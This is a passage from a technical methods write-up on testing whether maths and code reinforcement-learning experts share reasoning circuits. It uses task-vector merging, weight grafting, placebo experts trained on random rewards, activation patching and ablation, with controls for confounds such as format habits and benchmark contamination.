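This makes it hard to locate a skill. Suppose, as an invented example, that the complete vector adds 20 points, the head alone adds 16 and the remainder alone adds 18. The head is sufficient for 80% of the gain, but removing it lowers the gain by only two points. One researcher could use these scores to claim that the skill is in the head, and another could use them to claim that it is in the remainder. The interaction between the two parts is 20 − 16 − 18 = −14 points, which is strong redundancy within a single expert.

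A successful graft doesn't show that the skill is only in the grafted weights. Redundancy between maths and code vectors is also less remarkable if two parts of one maths vector are just as redundant.

Some of this redundancy may have little to do with reasoning. The three experts started from a raw pretrained model, and all of them improved greatly on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. SimpleRL, which trained only on maths, raised the score from 35.2% to 64.0%. But the base model already scored 70.7% on HumanEval+, another such set, and SimpleRL added less than one point there. Maths training probably fixed how the model formatted its MBPP+ answers more than it taught programming. If a small change to the weights is enough to fix formatting, either half of the task vector could provide it.

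Sun and colleagues also report that the heads of different experts conflict more than their remainders do. Their merging method therefore uses mainly the remainders and adds back the heads only as far as they agree. Heads and remainders should be tested separately in a maths–code exchange, because a strong conflict between the heads could hide a useful similarity between the remainders.

### Moving a change into a different model

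Weights can be grafted into a model other than the checkpoint from which training started. Zbeeb and colleagues added the weight difference between their GRPO and supervised models to Qwen2.5-Instruct, which was fine-tuned differently. They describe a mask for choosing layers or modules, but they transferred the whole difference vector.

In the 1.5B model, the vector raised the GSM8K score from 45.1% to 47.7%, and adding the instruction "Think step by step" raised it to 50.0%. The last 2.3 points may come from the instruction alone, because the comparison has no score for the original recipient with the same prompt. The GRPO model that supplied the vector scored 46.8% with this prompt, less than the grafted recipient, so the recipient's existing abilities contributed to the result.

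This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model uses abilities it already has, but it can't show that these abilities share a circuit, since a vector could improve several separate circuits. The vector might also contain more than the effects of reinforcement learning. If the GRPO run didn't start from the supervised model, subtracting that model's weights puts the supervised changes into the vector with their signs reversed.

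Subtracting the vector from the recipient cut the GSM8K score to 33.4%. Zbeeb and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector contributes strongly to reasoning, but moving a model the same distance in a random direction might also harm it. Subtracting a random vector with the same length in every matrix would test this. The score also varied with the coefficient. With the prompt included, it was 47.2% at a coefficient of 0.5, 50.0% at 1 and 48.1% at 1.5. A graft may therefore fail only because it's too strong or too weak for its recipient.

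### Exchanging the gate and the machinery

No published study seems to have exchanged parts of two RLVR experts in a way that could distinguish gated from parallel circuits. The test would split each expert's task vector into two parts:

maths vector u = maths gate change + maths machinery change

code vector v = code gate change + code machinery change

The gate changes affect when a mechanism runs, and the machinery changes affect how well it runs. The main model combines the maths gate change with the code machinery change and is tested on maths problems. If the two gates control the same machinery, the code machinery change should work as a substitute for the maths one, but if each domain has separate machinery, it should have no effect.

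The reverse combination pairs the code gate change with the maths machinery change, which helps distinguish gated circuits from fully shared ones. In a gated circuit, the code gate shouldn't switch on the mechanism for equations, but in a fully shared circuit the part labelled as a gate is common to both domains, so the code expert's version should work.

The table gives maths scores for the toy model. Every gate starts at 0.5 and all machinery at 2. Each run raises its gate to 1 and its machinery to 3.

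| Changes added to the base checkpoint | Shared | Gated | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maths gate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maths machinery | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Maths gate and maths machinery | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Maths gate and code machinery | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Code gate and maths machinery | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Adding the code machinery change to the maths gate change leaves the score at 2 in the parallel case but raises it by one point in the gated case. The code gate change adds nothing in either case.

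### Choosing the split without circularity

Researchers must decide which weight changes count as "machinery" before they score any exchanged model. If they instead searched the code vector for changes that improve maths, they would find some whether or not the two domains share a circuit, so the exchange could not show that they do.

One option is to divide the weights by type, roughly as Nief and colleagues did. The attention weights that determine where each head attends could be the gates, and the attention output matrices and feed-forward networks could be the machinery. Another option is to divide the model by depth, with the earlier layers as gates. A more careful split would use the base checkpoint. Lee and colleagues found target-reading heads in their base model by giving it worked examples, and a similar search could identify candidate machinery before either expert is trained.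 All of these labels are guesses, since a feed-forward layer can act as a gate and one attention head may do both jobs.

Using the same division for both experts avoids adding two changes to one weight. The exchanged model is then the code expert with the maths expert's weights in every gate position.

The plausibility of a proposed split can be checked within each domain separately. If the two parts behave like a gate and its machinery, the gain from improving both should exceed the sum of the gains from improving each alone. In the toy model, this difference, called the interaction, is 3 − 2 − 1.5 + 1 = +0.5 for the two maths parts. A strongly negative interaction, like the one between the invented head and remainder above, means that the parts are redundant and the split is unsuitable. A positive interaction supports the split but doesn't prove it, since two successive steps of one mechanism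 would also produce it.

A workable procedure is:

1. List a few possible splits before training the experts.
2. Test them on maths problems with parts of the maths expert, and on code problems with parts of the code expert.
3. Choose one split that gives a positive interaction in both domains.
4. Fix the split, the coefficients and the main comparison.
5. Score the exchanged models on new problems.

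If no split passes step 2, the exchange shouldn't go ahead. Lowering the standard until one passes would bring back the freedom the procedure is meant to remove.

### Comparing the exchange with random and second-seed grafts

A low score after the exchange may simply mean that parts from different training runs don't fit together. The second maths expert is a control for this. It was trained on the same problems as the first, so its machinery change should work with the first expert's gate change. If those two changes don't work together, a failed exchange with the code expert can't show whether maths and code share circuits.

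A random graft sets the other end of the scale. It can be made by again shuffling the entries within each matrix, this time in the code machinery change, and several shuffles are better than one. All three machinery changes also need the same overall length. Multiplying each complete change by its own single factor equalizes their lengths and preserves how each is distributed across the layers.

Suppose the models get these invented maths scores:

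| Changes added to the base checkpoint | Maths score |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Maths gate | 50 |
| Maths gate and random graft | 50 |
| Maths gate and code machinery | 54 |
| Maths gate and second maths machinery | 58 |
| Complete maths vector | 60 |

The code machinery produces (54 − 50) / (58 − 50) = 50% of the gain from the second maths run's machinery. This could mean that the domains share part of their machinery, or that code training fixed a general fault, such as unfinished answers. Adding the code machinery to the base checkpoint without the maths gate helps distinguish these explanations. If it adds 4 points there too, its effect doesn't depend on the gate, which suggests a general improvement. If it adds only 1 point, it works better with the gate open, as the gated hypothesis predicts.

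These comparisons use differences between pairs of models, so they need fewer problems than a full interaction contrast. If the difference between two models' scores on the same problem has a standard deviation of 17 points, as found earlier, about 140 problems would give an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference. Even with 500 problems, the 95% interval around the 50% estimate would run from about 30% to 70%, before allowing for differences between training runs.

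### Reading the outcomes

The table assumes that the second maths expert's parts work well with the first expert's. The code expert's part "works" if it does about as well as the second maths expert's, and "fails" if it does no better than a random graft.

| Code machinery with maths gate | Code gate with maths machinery | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Gated: separate gates control common machinery |
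| Works | Works | Shared: both domains use the whole circuit |
| Fails | Fails | Parallel, if both experts improved their machinery |
| Fails | Works | A common switch controls separate machinery |

The last case is possible, though it isn't one of the three main hypotheses. For example, a model might use one signal to start checking in every domain, but use different components to check equations than to check programs.

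A successful exchange is more informative than a failed one. If the chosen split accidentally puts half of the maths gate on the machinery side, the second maths expert would supply the missing half but the code expert wouldn't. The code exchange could then fail even if both domains used the same machinery. If it also failed with another split that passed the checks, this explanation would be less likely. Successful exchanges can mislead too, but usually because the code machinery improves performance generally. Measuring its effect without the maths gate can help reveal this.

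The exchange is also uninformative if either run left its machinery unchanged. For example, the maths expert may have improved the common machinery while the code expert only opened its gate. The code expert then has no machinery improvement to transplant, so the exchange fails just as it would if the circuits were parallel. It is therefore essential to check on code problems that the code expert's machinery change adds something to its gate change, and to do the same for the maths expert on maths problems.

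If both runs changed only the gates, or their changes to the machinery had no effect, each expert's full gain comes from its gate change. This may be common in RLVR, because evidence suggests that much of the machinery exists before training. The gated and parallel hypotheses then predict the same score for every exchange, as they do for every whole merge. Only switching off parts of the unchanged machinery could show whether both domains depend on it.

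## Confounds that merging introduces, and the controls for them

A merge or graft can produce the pattern one hypothesis predicts even when a different hypothesis is true. Mismatched training recipes, benchmark ceilings and small samples can cause this in any comparison of models. Other errors come from adding task vectors, or from what reinforcement learning teaches besides reasoning, and controlling for them requires extra models or different scoring.

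### Habits that both experts learn

Maths and code training may both teach a model to finish its answers in time, put the result where the checker reads it, write longer answers and sample with lower entropy. All four experts in *To Mix or To Merge* made similar gains on code, which suggests that these general improvements can produce the same transfer and redundancy as a shared circuit near its ceiling.

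Habits can account for large gains. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on maths problems, varying only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
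| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. They mostly did not improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

Much of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from a habit of writing Python. Before this training, the model wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, and 28.0% of the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with Python to 95.6%. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score to 64.4% without changing any weights. The habit doesn't explain all of the gain, because rewarding wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 when answers containing Python received no reward. Less repetition may also have contributed.

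This habit especially complicates a test of maths against code, because a code expert may well write more Python in its maths answers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the extra Python alone could raise the maths score. In the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, answers with Python were right 39.9% of the time and answers without it 61.5%, and forcing the model to start with Python cut its score from 41.6% to 22.2%. The same change in habit could therefore be mistaken for shared reasoning in one model and for interference in the other. It makes sense to count the answers that contain Python in all four models of the test, and to repeat the test on a base checkpoint that rarely writes Python in maths answers.

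### Why random rewards can help

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards work, and the explanation affects what we can learn from a placebo expert.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one update, amplifies whatever the model already does often. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. When they removed clipping, the results depended heavily on the random seed, and some runs improved while others got worse.

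Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, conclude that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. In their account, clipping lowers entropy and makes the model more confident, but lower entropy isn't enough to improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They attribute these gains to accurate models writing few wrong answers, so that random rewards reinforce few of them.

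Benchmark contamination may also explain part of these gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a study in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%, which suggests that the Qwen model had seen many of them before. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since rewards other than correct answers changed the score on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

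Some reported gains may also be measured from a base score that is too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template sharply lowers the scores of Qwen base models, so training can appear to teach reasoning when it mostly teaches the model to handle the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised results. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores, and quite a few of the trained models scored below their properly evaluated base models.

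Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test questions can't fully explain their results. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pre-training and one after a little more training on more carefully chosen data. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one never finished above 9.5%. The effect of random rewards therefore depends on what the model can already do, as well as on the answers it trains on.

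*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open. For a merge test, it is enough to know that random-reward training can have large effects that differ between base checkpoints.

### Placebo experts

It helps to train two versions of the placebo expert, whose rewards don't depend on correctness. One is rewarded for any answer in the right format, so it measures what formatting contributes. The other is rewarded at random, so it includes any drift, loss of entropy or strengthened habits that training causes by itself.

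The placebo for the code expert should train on the same problems as the expert. Mao and colleagues found that the prompt matters even when rewards are random. They replaced maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%.

One random-reward placebo isn't enough. In the experiment where the later OLMo checkpoint reached 80.0%, its average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. A researcher who trained a single placebo could have concluded that random rewards have almost no effect or that they produce nearly all of the gain. Training several seeds takes a lot of compute, because each random-reward run has to generate as many answers as a real one. A format placebo probably takes less, since GRPO stops giving a signal once every answer has the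 right format. Its task vector may therefore be much shorter than the code expert's, so it is worth scoring the placebo both with its vector at the original length and with it scaled up to match the expert's.

The placebo goes through the same steps as the code vector. The table takes the code vector's maths scores from the invented grid used earlier, and supposes that the placebos average 42 and 59:

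| Added vector | Without maths vector | With maths vector | Transfer | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | | |
| Code | 43 | 59 | +3 | −4 |
| Placebo trained on code problems | 42 | 59 | +2 | −3 |

Two of the three points of transfer and three of the four points of redundancy appear without any reward for correct code. Only the remaining point of each can count as evidence that learning to write correct programs changed something the model also uses for maths.

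This comparison can also be too strict. If a model already has a shared checker but seldom uses it, random rewards might strengthen the checker by chance. The placebo would then improve maths performance through the circuit the test is meant to detect, and subtracting its effect would make the domains look more separate than they are. An effect that the placebo reproduces is therefore ambiguous and isn't evidence against sharing.

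### Scoring without format, length or entropy

Better prompting and scoring can remove some habits from the comparison without further training. Chandak and colleagues list simple causes of low baseline scores, including the wrong prompt format, poor answer extraction, unsuitable sampling temperatures and a short token limit. They also recommend including a few worked examples in the prompt. For the merge test, all four models should see the same examples, and the scorer should accept a correct final answer wherever it appears. If the code vector's benefit to maths then disappears, it probably came from format.

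Answer length is harder to control for. One method is to stop every answer at several fixed limits, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, ask for a final answer at each limit, and calculate the interaction there. If the merged model falls behind only at the shorter limits, it needs more tokens but is not less accurate. This method is better than comparing only answers of similar length, which would give each model a different mix of problems because models write more on hard ones.

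This matters most at large merge coefficients, where Wu and colleagues' merged Qwen3-8B wrote much longer answers and slipped into its thinking mode. A merged model that thinks at length is effectively using a different procedure from the experts it is compared with, so each score should be reported with the share of answers that have a separate reasoning trace.

One can control for entropy by running the four models over the same fixed solutions and choosing a sampling temperature for each so that their average entropies match. If the interaction persists, entropy is unlikely to be the cause. Chen and colleagues found that lower entropy alone doesn't improve accuracy, which suggests that this correction will often be small, but they studied maths rewards and not merges.

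### Interference from damage to the model

The merged model's weights did not occur in either training run. Each expert's later layers adapted to small changes in its own earlier layers, but in the merged model they also receive the effects of the other expert's changes. The maths score may fall because the network works less well in general, and a reader could mistake this for a conflict between the two domains' changes to a shared circuit.

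If merging causes general damage, performance should also fall on tasks unrelated to maths or code, such as predicting ordinary prose. At a coefficient of 0.6, Wu and colleagues' merge of five 4B experts scored no lower than the base model on tests of factual recall and reasoning over long documents. Moderate merges of RLVR experts therefore needn't cause broad damage, but full-strength merges need to be checked separately.

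#### Random vectors of the same size

Another control replaces the code vector with a random vector of the same length. Ren and colleagues used a similar control when they compared moves towards a merged model with random moves. They drew a number for every weight from the same normal distribution, then scaled the whole vector to the right length. This can put too much of the change in some layers and too little in others, so the random vector should match the code vector's length in each weight matrix.

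Even then, random vectors are gentler than trained ones. If a weight matrix changes by ΔW, its output for an input x changes by ΔWx. Random changes point in every input direction equally, and typically give

‖ΔWx‖ ≈ ‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖ / √n

where n is the number of inputs. A trained change that responds only to x would give ‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖. With 4,000 inputs, it moves the output about 63 times as far as a random change of the same length. Shuffling the individual entries of a trained change has nearly the same weakness. A merge that does more harm than such a vector may only show that training makes changes that real inputs activate.

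A stronger control shuffles whole rows of each matrix change. Each row holds the weights that feed one output, so this sends the same changes to the wrong outputs. The matrix still responds to the same inputs, and ΔWx has exactly the same length for any given input, but its direction no longer has any connection with what the code expert learned. (Later layers receive altered inputs, so there the match is only approximate.)

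The row-shuffled vector should be added to both the base checkpoint and the maths expert. If it lowers both scores equally, it causes general damage but no interaction. If it lowers the maths expert's score more, the expert's gain is fragile, and a similar result with the real code vector is weak evidence about code. Several shuffles are necessary because any one could be unusually harmful.

Using 32-bit weights is especially important for random vectors. If the change in Ren and colleagues' maths expert were spread evenly over eight billion weights, each would change by only about 0.000009. Rounding to bfloat16 would erase most of that change, and the control would look harmless because little of the random vector remained.

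#### Paths between the experts

Research on linear mode connectivity asks whether performance stays high along a straight line between two trained models. Ramesh and colleagues recount that models trained from the same starting point can often be mixed this way without extra errors. Scoring a series of mixtures, from all maths to all code, would test this for the maths and code experts. A barrier is a dip below the straight line between the two end scores.

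The absence of a barrier doesn't mean that the experts don't interact. To second order,

midpoint score − average of the experts' scores ≈ ¼ uᵀHv − ⅛ uᵀHu − ⅛ vᵀHv

Only the first term involves both vectors. In the invented grid, the experts score 60 and 43 on maths, an average of 51.5, and their midpoint scores 53. There is no barrier, even though the interaction at full strength is −4, because the curvature along each expert's own path outweighs it.

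This path also misses the full-strength merge, which is twice as far from the base checkpoint as the midpoint. A better path starts at the maths expert and adds the code vector gradually:

base + u + tv, with t rising from 0 to 1

A steady decline in the score as the merge coefficient t increases is compatible with an ordinary interaction or with harmful transfer. If the score stays steady until t = 0.8 and then collapses, and the model also becomes much worse at predicting ordinary prose, the merge has probably moved the weights outside the region where the network works properly. The results at lower coefficients may still be usable.

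#### Activation drift

Merging can also change the mean or spread of a network's activations. This is clearest when two unrelated networks are averaged. If a unit has a variance of 1 in each network and a correlation of ρ between them, its variance in the average is (1 + ρ)/2. With no correlation, the variance halves, and this variance collapse weakens the signal that later layers receive. A correction called REPAIR, developed for networks that start from different random weights, rescales each unit so that its mean and spread match those expected from the two original networks.

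This should be a much smaller problem for RLVR experts trained from one base checkpoint. If a unit's activations have a correlation of 0.99 between the experts, averaging lowers the variance by only 0.5%. Adding two task vectors at full strength is more likely to push activations too far than to reduce their variance. Most language models also normalise the overall size of the activations in every layer, but this doesn't correct a shift in individual units.

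A merged model can have representations that differ consistently from an expert's, an effect known as representation bias. Ramesh and colleagues describe a method called Representation Surgery, which corrects it by training extra modules for each task on top of the merged model. Such modules could teach the model something new, so a circuit test should use simple rescaling instead:

1. Run the base checkpoint and both single-vector models on ordinary prose, and record each unit's mean and spread.
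2. Add the two vectors' separate shifts to the base values, to predict the merged model's values.
3. Rescale the merged model's units to match the prediction, then score it on maths and code again.

The calibration text should be prose, because calibrating on maths problems could erase a real interaction, such as a checker that responds too strongly to equations in the merged model. If the interference disappears after calibration on prose, general drift probably caused it.

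### Changes too small to interact

Near-additive merges can look like evidence for parallel circuits when they only reflect how small RLVR's weight changes are. For example, Ren and colleagues used TIES to merge pairs of maths, code and instruction-following experts trained from Mistral-Small-3-24B. The maths score stayed at 77.9 and the code score fell only from 73.9 to 73.4, but two maths experts might have merged with just as little loss.

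Merging two maths experts is therefore the essential control. Additivity between maths and code is evidence that the runs changed different things only if two maths vectors of the same length are clearly redundant.

Larger coefficients can make a weak test more sensitive. Raising both merging coefficients from 1 to 1.5 should multiply the interaction by 2.25, provided the second-order expansion still holds. An interaction of −2 points between two maths experts, which would probably be undetectable with 500 problems, would then become about −4.5 points.

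Large coefficients can bring back general damage and overlong answers, so the maths–code merge, the same-domain merges and the row-shuffled controls should all move to them together. The coefficients are too large once the shuffled vectors start to cause their own interactions. If that happens before the same-domain merge shows any redundancy, no coefficient will make the test work, and the only remaining option for a merge is a finer measure, such as the log-probability of fixed solutions.

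### Separate circuits that behave as one

Two separate circuits can also be redundant if either can do the job. A model might catch a wrong product by recalculating it, or by noticing that the result is far too large. Suppose maths training raises the first check's success rate from 50% to 80%, code training does the same for the second, and the two checks succeed or fail independently. The first row below gives the chance of catching the error. The second row gives the chance of success on a problem that needs both circuits.

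| | Base | Maths vector | Code vector | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either circuit is enough | 75% | 90% | 90% | 96% | −9 points |
| Both circuits are necessary | 25% | 40% | 40% | 64% | +9 points |

The two rows have the same circuits with the same improvements and differ only in the problem. Even so, the first result looks like a shared circuit near its ceiling, and the second looks like a gate and the machinery it controls.

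In the first case, the failure rate falls from 25% to 10% with either vector and to 4% with both, so each vector removes 60% of the remaining failures whether or not the other is present. In the second case, each vector multiplies the success rate by 1.6. The interaction would therefore be zero if the analysis used the logarithm of the failure rate in the first case and of the success rate in the second. This is only weak evidence for separate circuits, since a single circuit could happen to produce the same numbers. Switching off one check in the merged model would be a more decisive test.

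Compensation can also hide interference. If the code vector damages the recalculating check but strengthens the estimate of size, the maths score may not change. The experts would then look independent even though one had damaged a circuit that the other improved.

Benchmarks that mix skills cause similar confusion, since maths training may help with science questions only by improving arithmetic. For Wu and colleagues' 8B model, the five experts' gains on GPQA-Diamond, added together and multiplied by the coefficient of 0.6, predict a gain of 8.4 points, exactly what the merge achieved. The total score can't show whether maths training helped with calculation and science training with other questions, or whether both improved a common skill that still had room to grow.

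The maths–code test has the same difficulty, because programming problems can need number theory and some maths problems are easiest to solve with a program. Before seeing any results, researchers should label which skills each problem requires and calculate transfer and interaction separately for each group. They can also use the prompt to supply the step that needs the other domain's skill. If the maths vector no longer helps with physics questions once the prompt includes the results of the arithmetic, it was probably improving the arithmetic. For programming, the prompt could include the formula and leave only the program to write. If the benefit remains, it is better evidence of a common skill such as checking, though it could still come from shared habits.

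### Confounds and their controls

The last column gives the conclusion that a researcher would be most likely to draw by mistake.

| Confound | Symptom | Control | Wrongly favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs teach format, length or low entropy | Placebos help too, or transfer shrinks under fairer scoring | Several placebo experts; format-blind scoring; equal token limits; matched entropy | Shared |
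| One run changes the solution method, such as using Python for maths | The score changes along with how often the model uses the method | Count each method; repeat with another base checkpoint | Shared |
| A placebo strengthens real reasoning | Large placebo gains that vary by seed | Treat effects the placebo reproduces as ambiguous | Parallel |
| The merge damages the whole network | Prose prediction worsens; the score drops suddenly along the path | Row-shuffled vectors; gradual addition of the code vector | Shared, with the domains in conflict |
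| Activations drift | Units shift on ordinary prose | Rescale activations using prose | Shared, with the domains in conflict |
| Weight changes are too small | Same-domain merges are additive too | Larger coefficients; same-domain merges | Parallel |
| Either of two circuits is enough | Failure rates multiply | Analyse the log failure rate; switch off each circuit | Shared |
| A problem needs two circuits | Success rates multiply | Analyse the log success rate; supply one of the steps | Gated |
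| The benchmark mixes skills | Transfer comes mainly from one type of question | Score each type separately | Shared |

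## Checking the circuits inside the merged model

If training only opened gates, we can distinguish gated circuits from parallel ones by disabling components, but not by merging or swapping weights. If disabling a checking head stops the merged model from catching errors in both equations and programs, both domains depend on that head.

Researchers can run the same test in the base checkpoint or in either expert, so it doesn't require a merge. But merging can reveal an interaction between the two vectors, such as when the merged model gains less than their separate gains predict. Internal tests can then show whether the shortfall passes through the checker or through something unrelated to it.

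### Finding the components that check a result

The short text suggested for grafting, "17 × 6 = 112, which is", also works here. We measure the log-odds of "wrong" against "right" as the next word. A second text is identical but gives the correct product, 102. Activation patching copies a component's output (its activation) from a run on one text into a run on the other:

1. Run the model on the text with the error and store every component's output.
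2. Run it on the correct text and record the log-odds.
3. Run it on the correct text again, but replace one component's output at one position with the stored output.
4. Divide the change in log-odds by the difference between the two unpatched runs.

If the log-odds are +2 with the error, −2 without it and +1 after patching, the component restores 75% of the difference.

A head that only copies digits to later layers would also score well, so a high score doesn't prove that the component compares anything. Patching in the component's output from a different wrong equation, such as 8 × 7 = 58, helps distinguish the two cases. That output should still push the answer towards "wrong" if the component carries a verdict, but probably won't if it carries digits. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) similarly uses patches from a different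 question to separate general support for reasoning from the numbers and names in one problem.

The search on programs works the same way, using a correct loop and a faulty one. The prompts should require different words for the same verdict in the two domains, for example by asking whether the equation is right and whether the program has a bug. Otherwise the search may find a component that only promotes the word "wrong".

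To find a maths gate, we can compare a text in which the model judges an equation with one in which it only copies the equation, then look for earlier components that turn on the model's check of the equation when we patch them. Comparing right and wrong equations will miss the gate, because it is open for both.

### What ablation should show

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. The average should come from the merged model, because merging can shift activations. The table is based on the assumption that no other component takes over when one is ablated.

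| Component switched off in the merged model | Shared | Gated | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison component found with equations | Maths and code fail | Maths and code fail | Only maths fails |
| Comparison component found with programs | Maths and code fail | Maths and code fail | Only code fails |
| Switch found with equations | No such component | Only maths fails | Only maths fails, if its circuit has a switch |

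To separate shared from gated circuits, we also need to rule out components that merely read digits, because disabling one of those also harms only maths. We can test for this by replacing the candidate's output with its output on another equation. A switch carries only the signal to start checking, so the model should still judge the current equation correctly. A digit reader would pass on the wrong numbers, causing the model to misjudge the equation.

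### Components that every task needs

An ablation that harms both domains is weaker evidence of a shared checker than it looks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five small models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit did. In one model, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks that plausibly do general work any task requires.

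The gap rose to 29.4 points when the circuits consisted of individual feed-forward neurons instead of whole components. But few of the same neurons mattered from one example to the next, so these circuits described individual examples better than the task.

The maths–code test therefore needs a task that involves no checking, and random ablations that match the candidate in number and type of components. Suppose the merged model gets these invented accuracies:

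| Switched off | Judging equations | Judging programs | Copying a line of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 86% | 99% |
| Random components | 88% | 85% | 98% |
| Candidate A | 58% | 60% | 97% |
| Candidate B | 55% | 54% | 40% |

Candidate A could be a shared checker. Candidate B does more damage to both kinds of judging, but it also ruins copying, so it is probably general machinery.

Another useful comparison is with a much easier task of the same kind. *CircuitLens* (2026) looks for heads whose removal hurts a maths model more on 50 olympiad-style problems than on 50 single-step sums. It also corrects for problem length, which otherwise dominates its measure of how strongly a problem engages those heads.

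### Patching from one model into another

Activation patching can also use two models and one text. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced this as cross-model activation patching. The method runs the expert on a text and stores one component's output, then runs the base checkpoint on the same text with the stored output replacing that of the same component. If the base checkpoint improves, the expert's output is better than the one it replaced, and the base checkpoint can use it.

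One study examined how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model read which object was in each of seven boxes and then had to name the contents of one. Working backwards from the answer, the researchers found four groups of attention heads, 72 in total, that locate the right object by its position in the text and fetch its name. With all other heads ablated, these 72 matched the full model's accuracy of 66%.

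They then tested the same heads, without any adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Only the 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing further | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% | 88% |

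Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. Copying only the outputs of the name-fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the arithmetic model. So training on arithmetic had improved an existing circuit for a task that involves no arithmetic, which is the kind of sharing the maths–code test is meant to detect.

The 89% overstates how much of the improvement happened inside the original circuit. Goat-7B gained 16 points from training, and the 72 heads account for only 7 of them. Prakash and colleagues found that the arithmetic models' circuits had grown to 175 heads, roughly a superset of the original. The study covers only one skill, and these models learned it by supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

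A patched head's output reflects everything the donor model computed before that point, so an improvement doesn't show that training changed that head. As *Weight Patching* (2026) points out, activation patching finds where information takes effect, which may not be where the weights that produce it changed. Grafting the donor's weights for the same head would test whether the relevant weight changes are there.

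For maths and code, the most useful donor is the code expert run on an equation. If patching its checking heads into the base checkpoint improves the base's judgement of that equation about as much as patching in the maths expert's heads does, code training improved something that maths uses. The problems should be new, because patching can also locate memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) patched a Qwen model trained on spurious rewards into its base and recovered accuracy mainly through the feed-forward layers. The paper attributes this to contaminated knowledge and reports no such recovery in a Llama model.

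The merged model can also be the recipient. Suppose it flags correct equations as errors, but the maths expert doesn't. If replacing its checking heads' outputs with the maths expert's fixes this, the interference passes through those heads or something before them.

### Heads that survive a merge without their function

The closest precedent for ablating parts of two experts and their merges is *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, by Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026). They used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small model with 104 attention heads, to grade how harmful medical prompts are, and a second copy to refuse harmful requests. For each model, they searched for the smallest set of heads that preserved its performance when they ablated the rest.

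The grading model needed 76 of the 104 heads and the refusing model needed 63, with 46 in common. Chance alone predicts that much overlap, since two random sets of those sizes would share an average of 76 × 63 / 104 ≈ 46 heads.

The merged models still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that the grading model needed, yet no merged model graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly, compared with 77.0% for the grading model. A head can therefore stay important after a merge but no longer serve its original function. The merged models also relied on four to eight heads that neither source model had needed.

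The merged model must still be able to check results for ablation to disrupt that ability. Researchers should also repeat the search for checking components inside the merged model, rather than only ablating the heads found in each expert.

### Evidence that training changes when a mechanism runs

Ward and colleagues' backtracking experiment provides both a method for comparing domains and evidence about the base model. Their most effective direction came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually around the start of the previous sentence. It didn't directly promote words such as "wait", so they conclude that it represents something more abstract. The direction also worked better than several controls, although random noise increased the use of "Wait" too.

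One could compute this direction separately from maths texts and code texts, then add each to the merged model while it works in the other domain. If both directions cause more backtracking than random noise in both domains, they probably feed a common mechanism. The original prompts covered ten categories together, so the published result doesn't show whether maths and code share one.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild what training had added to nine reasoning models:

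1. Sort the sentences in a reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, according to its activations.
2. For each category, train a vector that, added to the base model's activations, makes it more likely to choose the reasoning model's next token.
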